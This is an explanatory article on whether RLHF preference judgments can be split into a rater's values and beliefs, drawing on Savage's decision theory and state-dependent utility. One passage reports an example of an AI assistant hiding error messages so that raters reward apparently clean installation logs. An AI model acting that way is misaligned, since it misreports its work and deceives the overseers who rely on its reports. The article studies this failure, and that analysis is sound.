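# Can human trajectory judgments be split into values and beliefs about the world?

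## What it means to split a trajectory judgment into values and beliefs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI agents when nobody can write the goal as a formula. The trainers show people pairs of short records of an agent's behaviour, ask which of each pair they prefer, and fit a numerical measure of good behaviour to the answers. The agent then learns to score highly on that measure. A person's answer depends on both what they want and what they believe is happening, and that belief may be wrong.

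*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates the problem with chess. Suppose a person who compares short stretches of play keeps preferring those in which the agent captures the opponent's queen. This person may like captures, but more probably wants the agent to win and believes that the side with the extra queen usually does. The two explanations predict the same answer for most pairs, but different answers when the capture is a mistake. In New York in 1956, masters watching the 13-year-old Bobby Fischer play Donald Byrne had just judged Fischer's position lost when he let Byrne take his queen on move 18. Fischer got a rook, two bishops and a pawn in return, and gave checkmate on move 41. In a record that stops at move 18, Byrne appears to be winning.

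### States, clips, rewards and values

A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. In chess, it is roughly the position on the board and whose turn it is. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as a legal move. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions recording what an agent did and what followed. A *clip* is a finite piece of a trajectory shown to a *rater*, the person giving judgments. Many papers use "partial trajectory" or "segment" instead of "clip".

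A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each state. A *world model* consists of the rater's beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each state. The rules of chess determine where a moved piece lands, but the agent's next turn comes only after the opponent replies, so a world model for chess has to include beliefs about how the opponent plays.

The *reward function* assigns each state, or each state and action, a number meant to express what the rater values for its own sake. For chess, the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the natural choice of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position along the way. The chapter says reward should express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and it warns against rewarding captures because an agent might then find ways to take pieces while losing the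 game.

Adding up the rewards inside a clip gives its *partial return*. The *value function* looks forward instead. It gives the total reward one can expect from a state onwards:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots \mid \text{start in } s\,\right]$$

where the average runs over futures that a particular policy and a particular world model generate. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.) The name is unfortunate for the present subject, because a value function is already a mixture. Change the rater's beliefs about the opponent and $V$ changes, though the rater wants exactly what they wanted before.

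The *advantage* of an action is how much more future reward it is expected to bring than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Suppose a rater assigns a reward of 10 to a win and 0 to anything else, and thinks the agent wins half its games from the current position, so the position's value is 5. If the rater thinks capturing the queen raises the chance of winning to 70 per cent, the capture is worth 7 and its advantage is 2.

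### From scores to choices

People are not perfectly consistent, so reward learning needs a rule that turns the merits of two clips into a probability of choosing one of them. Nearly everyone uses the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. Each clip gets a score, and

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a lead of 4 gives 98 per cent, so the scale of the scores also reflects how reliable the rater is. The rule is still commonly used. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to raters who compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles.

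The rule doesn't specify what goes into the score, so the two chess raters can make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose clip A ends with the queen captured, and clip B starts from the same position and ends after a quiet move. A rater who likes captures, and gives them a reward of 2, scores A two points higher and picks it 88 per cent of the time. With the numbers above, the rater who cares only about winning expects 7 after clip A and 5 after clip B, so this rater also scores A two points higher and picks it 88 per cent of the time.

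### What it takes for data to identify something

An unknown is *identified* when no other value of it would have produced the same choices, however many we observed. Allowing unlimited data sets sampling error aside. If a rater picks clip A in 88 of 100 trials, A's lead in score is 2, give or take about 0.3. With 10,000 trials, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.03. But no number of trials on this one pair will show whether the two points come from liking captures or from expecting a win. Whether a large and varied set of clips can show this depends on what we assume about how raters arrive at their scores.

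Splitting a judgment into values and beliefs also takes more than finding a reward function and a set of beliefs that together reproduce every answer, because other pairs may reproduce them too. In their main theorem, Marklund and Van Roy first prove from two axioms that some combination of rewards and value estimates fits the rater's preferences between clips. They then prove that in *every* combination that fits, the rewards rank long-run futures as the rater does. Without the second result, a learning algorithm could fit the preferences perfectly and still learn the wrong goal. Decision theorists have long known that such fits may not be unique when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the worth of a prize varies with the state of the world.

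A definition of the split must also specify how much the judgments should determine. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest case, in which a rater sees whole trajectories and scores them by total reward. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in total reward, so the full set of probabilities determines every trajectory's total up to a shared constant. The rewards of individual steps can remain undetermined, but this doesn't affect which policy is best, since that depends only on the totals. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) allows this ambiguity in its definition. It counts a model of choice as identifiable if every reward function that best fits unlimited data has the same optimal policies as the true one.

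Their best counterexample also shows that error-free data can be insufficient for identification. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a risk that brings either a win or a loss of 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. A rater who never errs and compares one-step clips by the reward inside them prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss in both cases, so even unlimited answers from this rater can't determine the best action.

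Some inconsistency in the rater would help, because the rater would make more mistakes when two clips are closer in worth. Under the logistic rule above, the rater would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. The worth of the win is now identified, but this is hardly a practical way to measure it. A proof of identification assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many comparisons are needed.

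### What the split is for

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream but chose vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell from her choice alone which response would help her.

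The assistant can do better than Alice here only if it knows something about food that she does not. In general, the split is useful when an agent knows more than the rater, and such an agent should keep the rater's values and replace the rater's false beliefs. Suppose a chess agent has worked out that taking the queen in clip A leaves it with a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the rater who wants wins learned this, they would give clip A an expected 3 against clip B's 5 and choose A only 12 per cent of the time, while the rater who likes captures would still choose A 88 per cent of the time. Splitting a judgment partly means predicting what the rater would prefer if better informed.

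The same goes for an agent that has to work somewhere new. Its beliefs about the old environment may be false in the new one, but its values carry over. In one variant of chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their own pieces. An agent that has learned to value winning can start studying this variant at once, but one that has learned to value capturing pieces will play it badly however long it studies.

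A learner that only has to predict a rater's choices doesn't need to separate values from beliefs. The total score is enough to forecast which clip the rater will pick or to flag answers that look like slips. These forecasts will hold as long as the rater's beliefs don't change.

### Where beliefs enter a comparison

A rater may be wrong about what happened in the clip, what will happen after it, or what the agent can do.

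A rater who sees less than the agent does can't be sure what happened. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software by running commands and can hide the error messages. A rater who reads a log without errors has to guess whether nothing went wrong or the agent hid the errors. A trusting rater will prefer the clean log, and so will reward the agent for hiding its failures. This rater is wrong about what already happened, but their values and their beliefs about how software behaves after a failed installation are sound. Chess clips don't have this problem because the rater can see the whole board.

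Beliefs about what will happen next affect trajectory judgments because clips end before the events they show have played out. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. If only the rewards inside the clips count, the first car scores higher, since it has not yet hit anything and the other car has. Knox and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that most people would prefer the escape. To prefer it, a rater has to add an estimate of the reward that will follow from the state in which each clip ends. The partial return plus this estimate is called the bootstrapped return.

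That estimate depends on a policy as well as a world model, so the rater's beliefs about the agent's abilities affect it. Two raters can agree about the road, the physics and the value of arriving early, and still disagree about a clip because only one of them thinks the car drives well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road far from it. The short road is better if the car can repeat the drive exactly and keep driving well afterwards, but the long road is better for a clumsier car. A rater who overestimates the car's ability will therefore teach it to take the cliff road.

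The rater's answers will train a new agent, so the ideal beliefs for the rater are not necessarily the true ones about the agent in the clips. Dandekar and colleagues call a set of beliefs ideal if the resulting answers train the best policy that any answers about the given pairs of clips could produce. They then bound the loss when the rater's beliefs depart from this ideal. If the rater misjudges the worth of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that is ten times the misjudgment. The proof assumes that the answers are noiseless and concern single steps, and that the agent stores a separate decision for each state.

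They also simulated the problem on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, using an agent that sometimes acted at random and an artificial rater with a fixed belief about how often it did. When the agent never acted at random, a rater with the correct belief produced an agent with an average return of 7.92, and one that assumed 30 per cent randomness produced an agent with 1.71. When half the agent's actions were random, the average return was −7.36 with the correct belief and −8.45 with a rater that assumed no randomness. Accurate beliefs about the agent usually helped in this experiment, but with 10 per cent randomness, the rater that wrongly assumed none produced the better agent, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47.

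Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people's judgments. One group of participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one. With 46 people in each group after screening, those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

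Another possible objection is that the crash changed how much people cared about safety at that moment, rather than what they believed about the car. The researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and those who had seen the crash wrote more worried remarks. This favours the belief explanation but does not rule out the other, since someone who had just started to care more about safety would probably write worried remarks too.

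### Good outcomes and good decisions

Even a rater with settled values and beliefs may be answering either of two questions: whether things turned out well, or whether the agent chose sensibly given what it could know at the time. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so it is a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins and the agent gains 99. A rater who judges outcomes will score the clip by its rewards and the state it reaches, while one who judges decisions will score it by the advantage of each action, which averages over everything that might have happened. The two scores agree when the results of actions are certain and the rater measures both against the best available play. When results depend on chance, the difference between the scores is exactly the agent's luck.

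The two questions also draw on different beliefs. A rater judging an outcome needs a view of where the final state will lead, while a rater judging a decision needs a view of the odds at the moment of choice, including the odds of events that the clip doesn't show. A learning algorithm that mistakes answers to one question for answers to the other will attribute values or beliefs to the rater that they don't hold. For example, if the rater praises the winning ticket, the algorithm may infer that they like gambling or believe the odds are good.

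Knox and colleagues suspected that people can give either kind of judgment, and that training or interface design can steer them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can be steered towards particular ways of scoring. Their raters compared clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. In one version, tunnels send the vehicle to a random exit, and if it comes out on top of a sheep, it loses 50 points and the episode ends. A clip with better decisions can therefore end in a worse position than another clip.

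Showing raters the computed scores brought their answers close to the rule the researchers were targeting, and so did training them in that rule. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some rules in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, raters had to apply their training in a new domain. Their answers did not conform to one of the rules, possibly because the exercise tired them.

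Instructions may not be enough to stop people from judging a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3 and reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they were given the same odds both times. Participants whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count. A pre-registered replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found that outcomes changed how people rated decisions.

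Baron and Hershey gave their students the odds because, without them, an outcome is fair evidence about a decision. People who rate clips seldom get the odds. When a car takes a bend and skids, a rater may mark the clip down because they dislike skids, because the skid suggests that the road was icy and the driver should have known, or because they have the same bias as the students. All three appear in the comparison as a lower score for the same clip.

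## Why the same preferences fit many pairs of beliefs and values

Economists and statisticians faced this problem long before anyone trained an agent on human comparisons, when they wanted to measure people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if a coin lands heads presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads, provided that $10 is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one. An ice-cream seller may need the money more when it rains, and so could bet on rain even if they thought it slightly less likely than heads.

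The van owner's utility for money is state-dependent, meaning that it varies with the state of the world. A *state of the world* here specifies every fact the person is unsure about, such as whether it will rain, so it is not the same as a state in a trajectory.

### What the classic theorems prove

Leonard Savage gave the standard account of how choices reveal beliefs in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described a decision in terms of *states* of the world, *consequences* that a person might face, and *acts*, which assign a consequence to each state. Gaifman and Liu discuss his example of a man making an omelet in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet when the egg is good and no omelet when it is rotten. If he breaks it into a saucer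 first, he gets a six-egg or a five-egg omelet and has a saucer to wash. He can also throw the egg away and make a five-egg omelet.

The man's choice depends on how likely he thinks it is that the egg is rotten, and on how much he minds washing saucers. Savage worked in the opposite direction, from choices to beliefs and desires. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, then there is a probability $p$ for each state and a utility $u$ for each consequence such that the person prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

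$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

This is the *subjective expected utility* model. Savage's proof requires infinitely many states, so his version has an integral instead of the sum. Textbooks usually add that the probabilities are unique and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

Most of the postulates require a kind of consistency, for example that a person who prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$ also prefers $f$ to $h$. The third and fourth are the ones that matter for separating beliefs from values, and both concern events, which are sets of states. An event is *null* for a person who doesn't care what they would receive if it happened. The third postulate requires that someone who prefers one prize to another when both are certain also prefers it when the choice affects what they receive only if some event happens,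 unless that event is null. The fourth requires that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on heads when the prize is $100 must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is $9.

With these in place, Savage could define the more likely of two events as the one a person would rather bet on. To turn this ranking into numbers, he assumed that the world can be divided as finely as one likes, for example by a long series of coin tosses. Suppose a person divides the world into a thousand events that they rank as about equally likely. If they would rather bet on rain than on any 300 of these events together, but not on any 301, then their probability of rain is about 0.3.

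Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a similar result with a finite number of states in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963). In their setting, a horse race whose odds are a matter of opinion pays out tickets for a roulette wheel whose odds everyone knows. Their proof makes it easier to see where the unique probabilities come from. Basic consistency gives each state $s$ its own function $w_s$, and the worth of an act is the sum of $w_s(f(s))$ over the states. If the person also ranks roulette tickets the same way whichever horse wins, these functions must all have the same shape:

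$$w_s(x) = a_s\,u(x) + b_s, \qquad a_s > 0.$$

Dividing each $a_s$ by the sum of all the $a_s$ gives positive numbers that add up to one, which Anscombe and Aumann take as the person's probabilities. Baccelli points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) that one can always interpret the coefficients this way. But a large $a_s$ might instead mean that prizes matter more to the person in that state.

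### The rescaling argument

Suppose a person's preferences fit the probabilities $p$ and the utility $u$. Pick any positive number $a(s)$ for each state. Multiply the state's probability by it, divide by the total $A = \sum_s p(s)a(s)$ so that the new probabilities add up to one, and divide the utility of every prize in that state by the same $a(s)$:

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)\,a(s)}{A}, \qquad v_s(x) = \frac{u(x)}{a(s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q(s)\,v_s(x) = \frac{p(s)\,u(x)}{A}.$$

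The expected utility of every act is now $1/A$ times what it was, so the order of the acts is the same. For example, suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, and a dollar has a utility of 1. A bet that pays $10 has an expected utility of 5 on either outcome, so the person is indifferent between the two bets. If we triple the weight of rain, its probability rises to 0.75. If we also make each dollar worth a third as much on wet days, the bet on rain has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10/3 = 2.5 and the bet on dry weather has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the person is still indifferent.

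This procedure can produce any set of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, concludes that we could attribute the same beliefs, such as equal probabilities for all states, to everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates, and explain every difference in their behaviour by their utilities.

Savage's theorem still holds: if each prize has the same utility in every state, only one set of probabilities fits the preferences. The postulates guarantee that a description of the person meeting this condition exists, but not that it is the true one. Stricter postulates wouldn't help, because a description in which utilities vary by state can yield exactly the same preferences, and would therefore satisfy the same postulates.

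Baccelli observes that, within any state that isn't null, the rescaling doesn't change how the person ranks prizes, how they rank the differences between prizes, or how averse they are to risk. So choices can show that, if a bridge collapsed under someone, they would mind a broken leg more than twice as much as a sprain. But choices can't show how much a prize is worth in one state compared with another, and without that comparison they don't determine the probabilities.

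New evidence doesn't necessarily help separate beliefs from values either. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) considers a person who learns that an event has occurred and updates by Bayes' rule. Two descriptions of this person with different starting probabilities lead to different updated ones, but they still imply the same choices. This is because ruling out some states multiplies the probabilities of all the others by a common factor, which doesn't change the order of the acts.

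The difficulty also doesn't depend on people maximising expected utility, which they often fail to do. Many models of people who don't maximise it keep versions of the third and fourth postulates, and Baccelli argues that the same problem arises for these models. In his later paper, he also shows that beliefs and utilities can both vary with the *act* a person chooses in ways that cancel out. The dispute about what preferences reveal is therefore largely separate from the dispute about how well people handle probabilities.

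### Dollars and yen

The choice of a constant prize matters when there are two candidates for it. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) gives an example with two currencies. A woman is unsure whether a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, and can change money freely at whichever rate turns out to hold. She is offered three tickets, each of which pays one dollar at a different one of the three rates and nothing at the others. She is indifferent between the tickets, and in general cares only about the average number of dollars she would get across the three states.

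An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in every state concludes that she gives each exchange rate a probability of 1/3. Another observer keeps accounts in yen. To this observer, the tickets pay 100 yen in one state, 125 in another and 150 in the last. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her indifference means that

$$100\,q_1 = 125\,q_2 = 150\,q_3.$$

The probabilities are then in the ratio 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150, or 30 to 24 to 20. These add up to 74, so the probabilities are 30/74, 24/74 and 20/74.

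| Yen per dollar | Probability if a dollar has constant worth | Probability if a yen has constant worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

The observers agree about everything she will do. Suppose she can have either one dollar or 125 yen, whatever the exchange rate. The 125 yen are worth $1.25, $1 or $0.83, depending on the rate. With equal probabilities, the average is $1.03, so the first observer expects her to take the yen. The observer who thinks in yen calculates that a dollar will bring her 121.6 yen on average, and so also expects her to take the 125 yen.

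Each observer has found probabilities and a state-independent utility that satisfy all the requirements of the theorems. Preferring constant utilities for their simplicity does not settle which description to use, because both descriptions have constant utilities and are equally simple, but their probabilities differ. Knowing where she lives and shops would help, since someone who buys her groceries in Osaka probably cares about yen. But the observers did not get that information from her choices between tickets. And if she mostly buys imported goods whose prices move with the exchange rate, perhaps neither currency has a constant worth to her.

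Baccelli also objects to justifying constant utility by its simplicity. Scientists often accept a convenient but slightly false assumption, such as a frictionless surface, because they can check how large the error is. But choices between bets can't show that constant utility is false when a state-dependent utility yields the same preferences. Economists who study insurance also don't assume constant utility, because people plausibly value money differently when they are ill.

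### Mr. Smith's bets

Aumann himself doubted that bets reveal beliefs when the event matters to the person betting. In a private letter that Jacques Drèze later published, the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), he gave the example of Mr. Smith, whose wife has to undergo an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli extends the example by making Mr. Smith a surgeon whose expert opinion would help his wife decide whether to have the operation. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks by offering him bets on the result.

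In every version of Baccelli's story, $x$ dollars have a utility of $x$ for Mr. Smith if his wife lives. The versions differ in how much utility money would have for him if she died.

A *cautious* husband would become averse to risk without her support, and $x$ dollars would then have a utility of $\sqrt{x}$ to him. Suppose he thinks the operation has an even chance of success, and he can choose between winning $100 if it fails and winning $100 if it succeeds and a wheel with five equal sectors also stops on red. He believes the first event has a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.1. But the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, and he switches. He isn't irrational, but his choices violate the fourth postulate, and a decision theorist can't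 tell from his bets which event he thinks is more likely. Karni and Schmeidler find the same pattern in life insurance, where people may be more averse to risk for their heirs than for themselves.

An *ascetic* husband would give up worldly things if his wife died and would then prefer less money to more, so that $x$ dollars would have a utility of $-x$. Suppose he thinks the operation has a 2/3 probability of success. He likes money on the whole, since a guaranteed dollar is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him. But he would pay to avoid a bet that wins if the operation fails, and would prefer a bet on an impossible event, which never pays out. On Savage's definition, he must therefore think an impossible event is more likely than the operation failing. He violates the third postulate, though Baccelli proves that he satisfies the fourth. Karni and Schmeidler mention a more ordinary violation of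 the third postulate, in which people prefer to carry an umbrella when it rains but not when it is sunny.

In both of these cases, the decision theorist finds out that something is wrong, but this doesn't happen if the husband is *devastated*. If his wife died, nothing would matter to him, so any amount of money would have the same utility. He thinks the operation has an even chance of success, but he will not give up a cent for a bet that pays when it fails. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and the theorem gives failure a probability of zero, so Mrs. Smith is wrongly told that her husband, a surgeon, is certain she will live.

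The operation's failure is a null event for him, and Savage treats every null event as one the person thinks has no chance of happening. Baccelli calls an event *cognitively null* if the person thinks it has no chance of happening and *conatively null* if they think it might happen but don't care what they get if it does. Both kinds lead to the same choices between acts, so these preferences don't show even which events a person thinks possible. Baccelli's example is a political expert who is sure that a candidate will win an election and thinks the result would be such a disaster that no winnings could console her. Someone who infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude that she thinks the candidate has no chance.

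Finally, a *downhearted* husband would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much, so that $x$ dollars would have a utility of $x/2$. He too thinks the chances are even and satisfies every postulate. A dollar is worth twice as much to him if the operation succeeds as if it fails, so the theorem gives success a probability of 2/3. This is probably the most troubling of the four cases, because the answer looks reasonable. If Mrs. Smith would accept a one-in-three risk of dying but not an even one, she will have an operation that she would have refused if she had gone by her husband's actual opinion.

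Baccelli shows that even if someone satisfies every postulate, the only thing an observer can safely conclude about their beliefs from their bets is that they give a probability above zero to any event in which they care what they receive. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, likewise argue that Anscombe and Aumann's probabilities may not be a person's beliefs, even when their preferences look state-independent. They favour a method that also uses hypothetical preferences, such as whether a man would rather have $50 with his wife dead or nothing with her alive.

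### Savage's reply

Savage thought that examples like this describe the prizes badly. For Mr. Smith, winning $50 when his wife has died is a different prize from winning $50 when she has recovered. Once the prizes include everything he cares about, their utility no longer depends on the state of the world, and the theorem should reveal his beliefs.

This is a reasonable account of what Mr. Smith cares about. It also answers the objection that constant utility is an arbitrary choice, because a prize that already includes everything important must be worth the same in every state where it occurs. The problem is that Savage's proof assumes that for each prize there is a *constant act*, which gives that prize in every state. For Mr. Smith, there would have to be an act that brings him $50 and a successful operation even in the states where the operation fails. Savage accepted this in his answer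 to Aumann, where he was willing to contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health.

Gaifman and Liu argue that constant acts are implausible even in everyday examples. In the omelet example, Savage's theory requires an act that makes a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. In another of Savage's examples, a woman who bought a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit sits on the beach while her friends swim, and the theory requires an act that gives her the pleasure of swimming with them anyway. People can imagine such impossible acts, but the theory also requires them to compare these acts with real options as if both were available. Gaifman and Liu prove that a much weaker assumption is enough when acts have finitely many possible results. Only two constant acts are needed, provided that the person prefers one to the other.

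Savage's redescribed prizes don't allow even this. Each prize's description includes the state in which it occurs, so no real act can deliver the same prize in two different states. Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, examines three ways of handling acts whose results contradict the state they occur in, and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. If we leave such acts out, for example, we never see Mr. Smith choose between winning a prize in one state and winning the same prize in the other, so any probabilities above zero will fit his choices. Including them makes the beliefs we infer depend on his answers about situations that can't arise.

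Baccelli adds that the reply is too broad, because it turns every possible case of state-dependent utility into a case of different prizes, including the cases that insurance economists study without difficulty. The third and fourth postulates were supposed to be conditions that a person's preferences might or might not meet, but under this reply state-dependence could never make preferences fail them.

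Savage may still be right about what people value, but his reply leaves us needing to know how much money is worth to a man if his wife dies, compared with its worth if she lives. Drèze, who had worked on the problem since the early 1960s, came to the same view of ordinary bets, in which the person can't influence which state occurs. His survey with Aldo Rustichini, *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, concludes that observable choices in such cases do not identify the person's probabilities.

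### Two raters and a bridge

The same thing can happen when people rate clips. In an invented example, Ruth and Carl compare two clips of a delivery robot. One clip ends as the robot drives onto an old bridge, and the other shows it taking a longer road. Both raters prefer the longer road, which they count as a harm of 1. Ruth believes the bridge has a 0.2 chance of collapsing and counts a collapse as a harm of 10. Carl believes the chance is only 0.02 but counts a collapse as a harm of 100.

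They both expect a harm of 2 from the bridge, so they will agree on every choice between crossing it and accepting a sure loss. Both would take the detour if it meant a loss of 1.9 and cross the bridge if it meant a loss of 2.1. We can't tell them apart by their errors either, because under the logistic rule both value the detour 1 higher than the bridge and choose it 73 per cent of the time.

Now suppose an engineer finds that the true chance of a collapse is 0.05. The expected harm of crossing is then 0.5 under Ruth's values, so the robot should take the bridge, and 5 under Carl's, so it should take the detour. Ruth's values favour the detour only when the chance is above 0.1, while Carl's favour it whenever the chance is above 0.01. If the true chance is between these two figures, the right route depends on which rater the robot is working for, and that can't be determined from their answers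 because they are identical.

Showing Ruth and Carl more bridges would not necessarily reveal how their beliefs and values differ. If Ruth thinks every bridge is ten times as likely to collapse as Carl does, and Carl minds a collapse ten times as much as she does, they will make the same judgment about every bridge. We could tell them apart if we already knew how likely each thought one bridge was to collapse, but that knowledge would have to come from evidence other than the clips.

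Ruth and Carl would disagree about some bets. If each point of gain or loss matters equally to them whatever happens to the bridge, Ruth would trade at most 2 points for a ticket that returns 10 if it collapses, and Carl would trade at most 0.2. Comparisons between two routes do not include such tickets. The example is weaker than the rescaling argument in one way, because the raters differ in some preferences that nobody has asked them about.

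A small change to Carl removes these differences. Suppose a collapse would cut his town off, so that everything he gained or lost afterwards would matter ten times as much to him as it does to Ruth, and that if the bridge holds, everything matters 0.82 times as much. He still gives a collapse a chance of 0.02 and counts it as a harm of 100. His values are now Ruth's, rescaled to offset his different probabilities, so he will pay the same 2 for the ticket. If an inspector's report halves the odds of a collapse, Ruth's probability falls to 0.11 and Carl's to 0.01, and both will still accept the same detours, now those costing up to 1.11. Their choices differ only when someone replaces both their probabilities with the same number, such as 0.05, at which Ruth would cross and Carl would not.

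The estimate a rater adds for what follows a clip is made up of such products of probability and worth. A rater who marks down a car for speeding towards a wall may think a crash is almost certain, or may think it is unlikely but terrible. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) note the same confounding in medical and legal decisions, where a high value can come from thinking an outcome likely or from caring about it a great deal.

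Reward learning does not need Savage's reply to describe such cases, because a reward function can already assign separate rewards to falling with a bridge and arriving by a detour. But a robot falls with the bridge only when the bridge collapses, so the clips never show that harm in a state where the bridge holds. The learner can therefore infer only the product of the harm's size and its chance, unless the rater also judges clips in which the bridge has already fallen.

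A robot that can't separate the two may still be able to act sensibly. Taking the detour for Ruth is 0.5 worse by her values than crossing the bridge, since the detour loses 1 and the bridge loses an expected 0.5. Crossing for Carl, as first described, is 4 worse by his values than taking the detour. The robot should therefore cross only if it is more than 8/9 sure that the rater's values are Ruth's. It has to get that confidence from something other than their choices of route, because both raters are equally likely to make those choices.

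## Beliefs about what happens after the clip ends

Ruth and Carl judged a clip that stopped as the robot drove onto the bridge, so their answers depended on what each expected to happen next. To learn values from judgments of such clips, an algorithm needs a rule for how raters take the unseen future into account.

### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose a clip runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$. Researchers have mainly used three scores:

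$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

$$\text{cumulative advantage} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\right]$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \text{partial return} + V(s_T)$$

Here $V_*(s)$ is the total future reward from state $s$ if the agent plays as well as possible, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first and plays as well as possible afterwards. $V$ without the star is the rater's own estimate of the reward that will follow, which may be wrong. Knox and colleagues call the negative of cumulative advantage *regret*. A clip of perfect play has zero regret, and any other clip has positive regret.

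Marklund and Van Roy use an example to compare the scores. A robot looks for treasure in a grid, and the rater wants it to reach the treasure quickly. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge. Clip B takes two steps towards the treasure. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, but one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

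For example, suppose the robot starts in cell 2 of a row of seven cells and the treasure is in cell 7. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure has a reward of 10. Clip A ends in cell 1, which is six steps from the treasure if the edge is a dead end and one step away if the row wraps around. Clip B ends in cell 4, which is three steps away in either case.

| Score | A, dead end | B, dead end | A, wraps around | B, wraps around |
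|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Partial return favours A whatever the rater believes, because A is shorter. The other two scores change with the rater's beliefs, but the gap between the two clips is always the same under both scores. This is because cumulative advantage equals bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state when actions have certain results and the rater's estimates assume the best play. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, the starting value cancels when both clips start in the same place. If both clips also run to the end of the task, the rater has no future to estimate, and all three scores predict the same choices.

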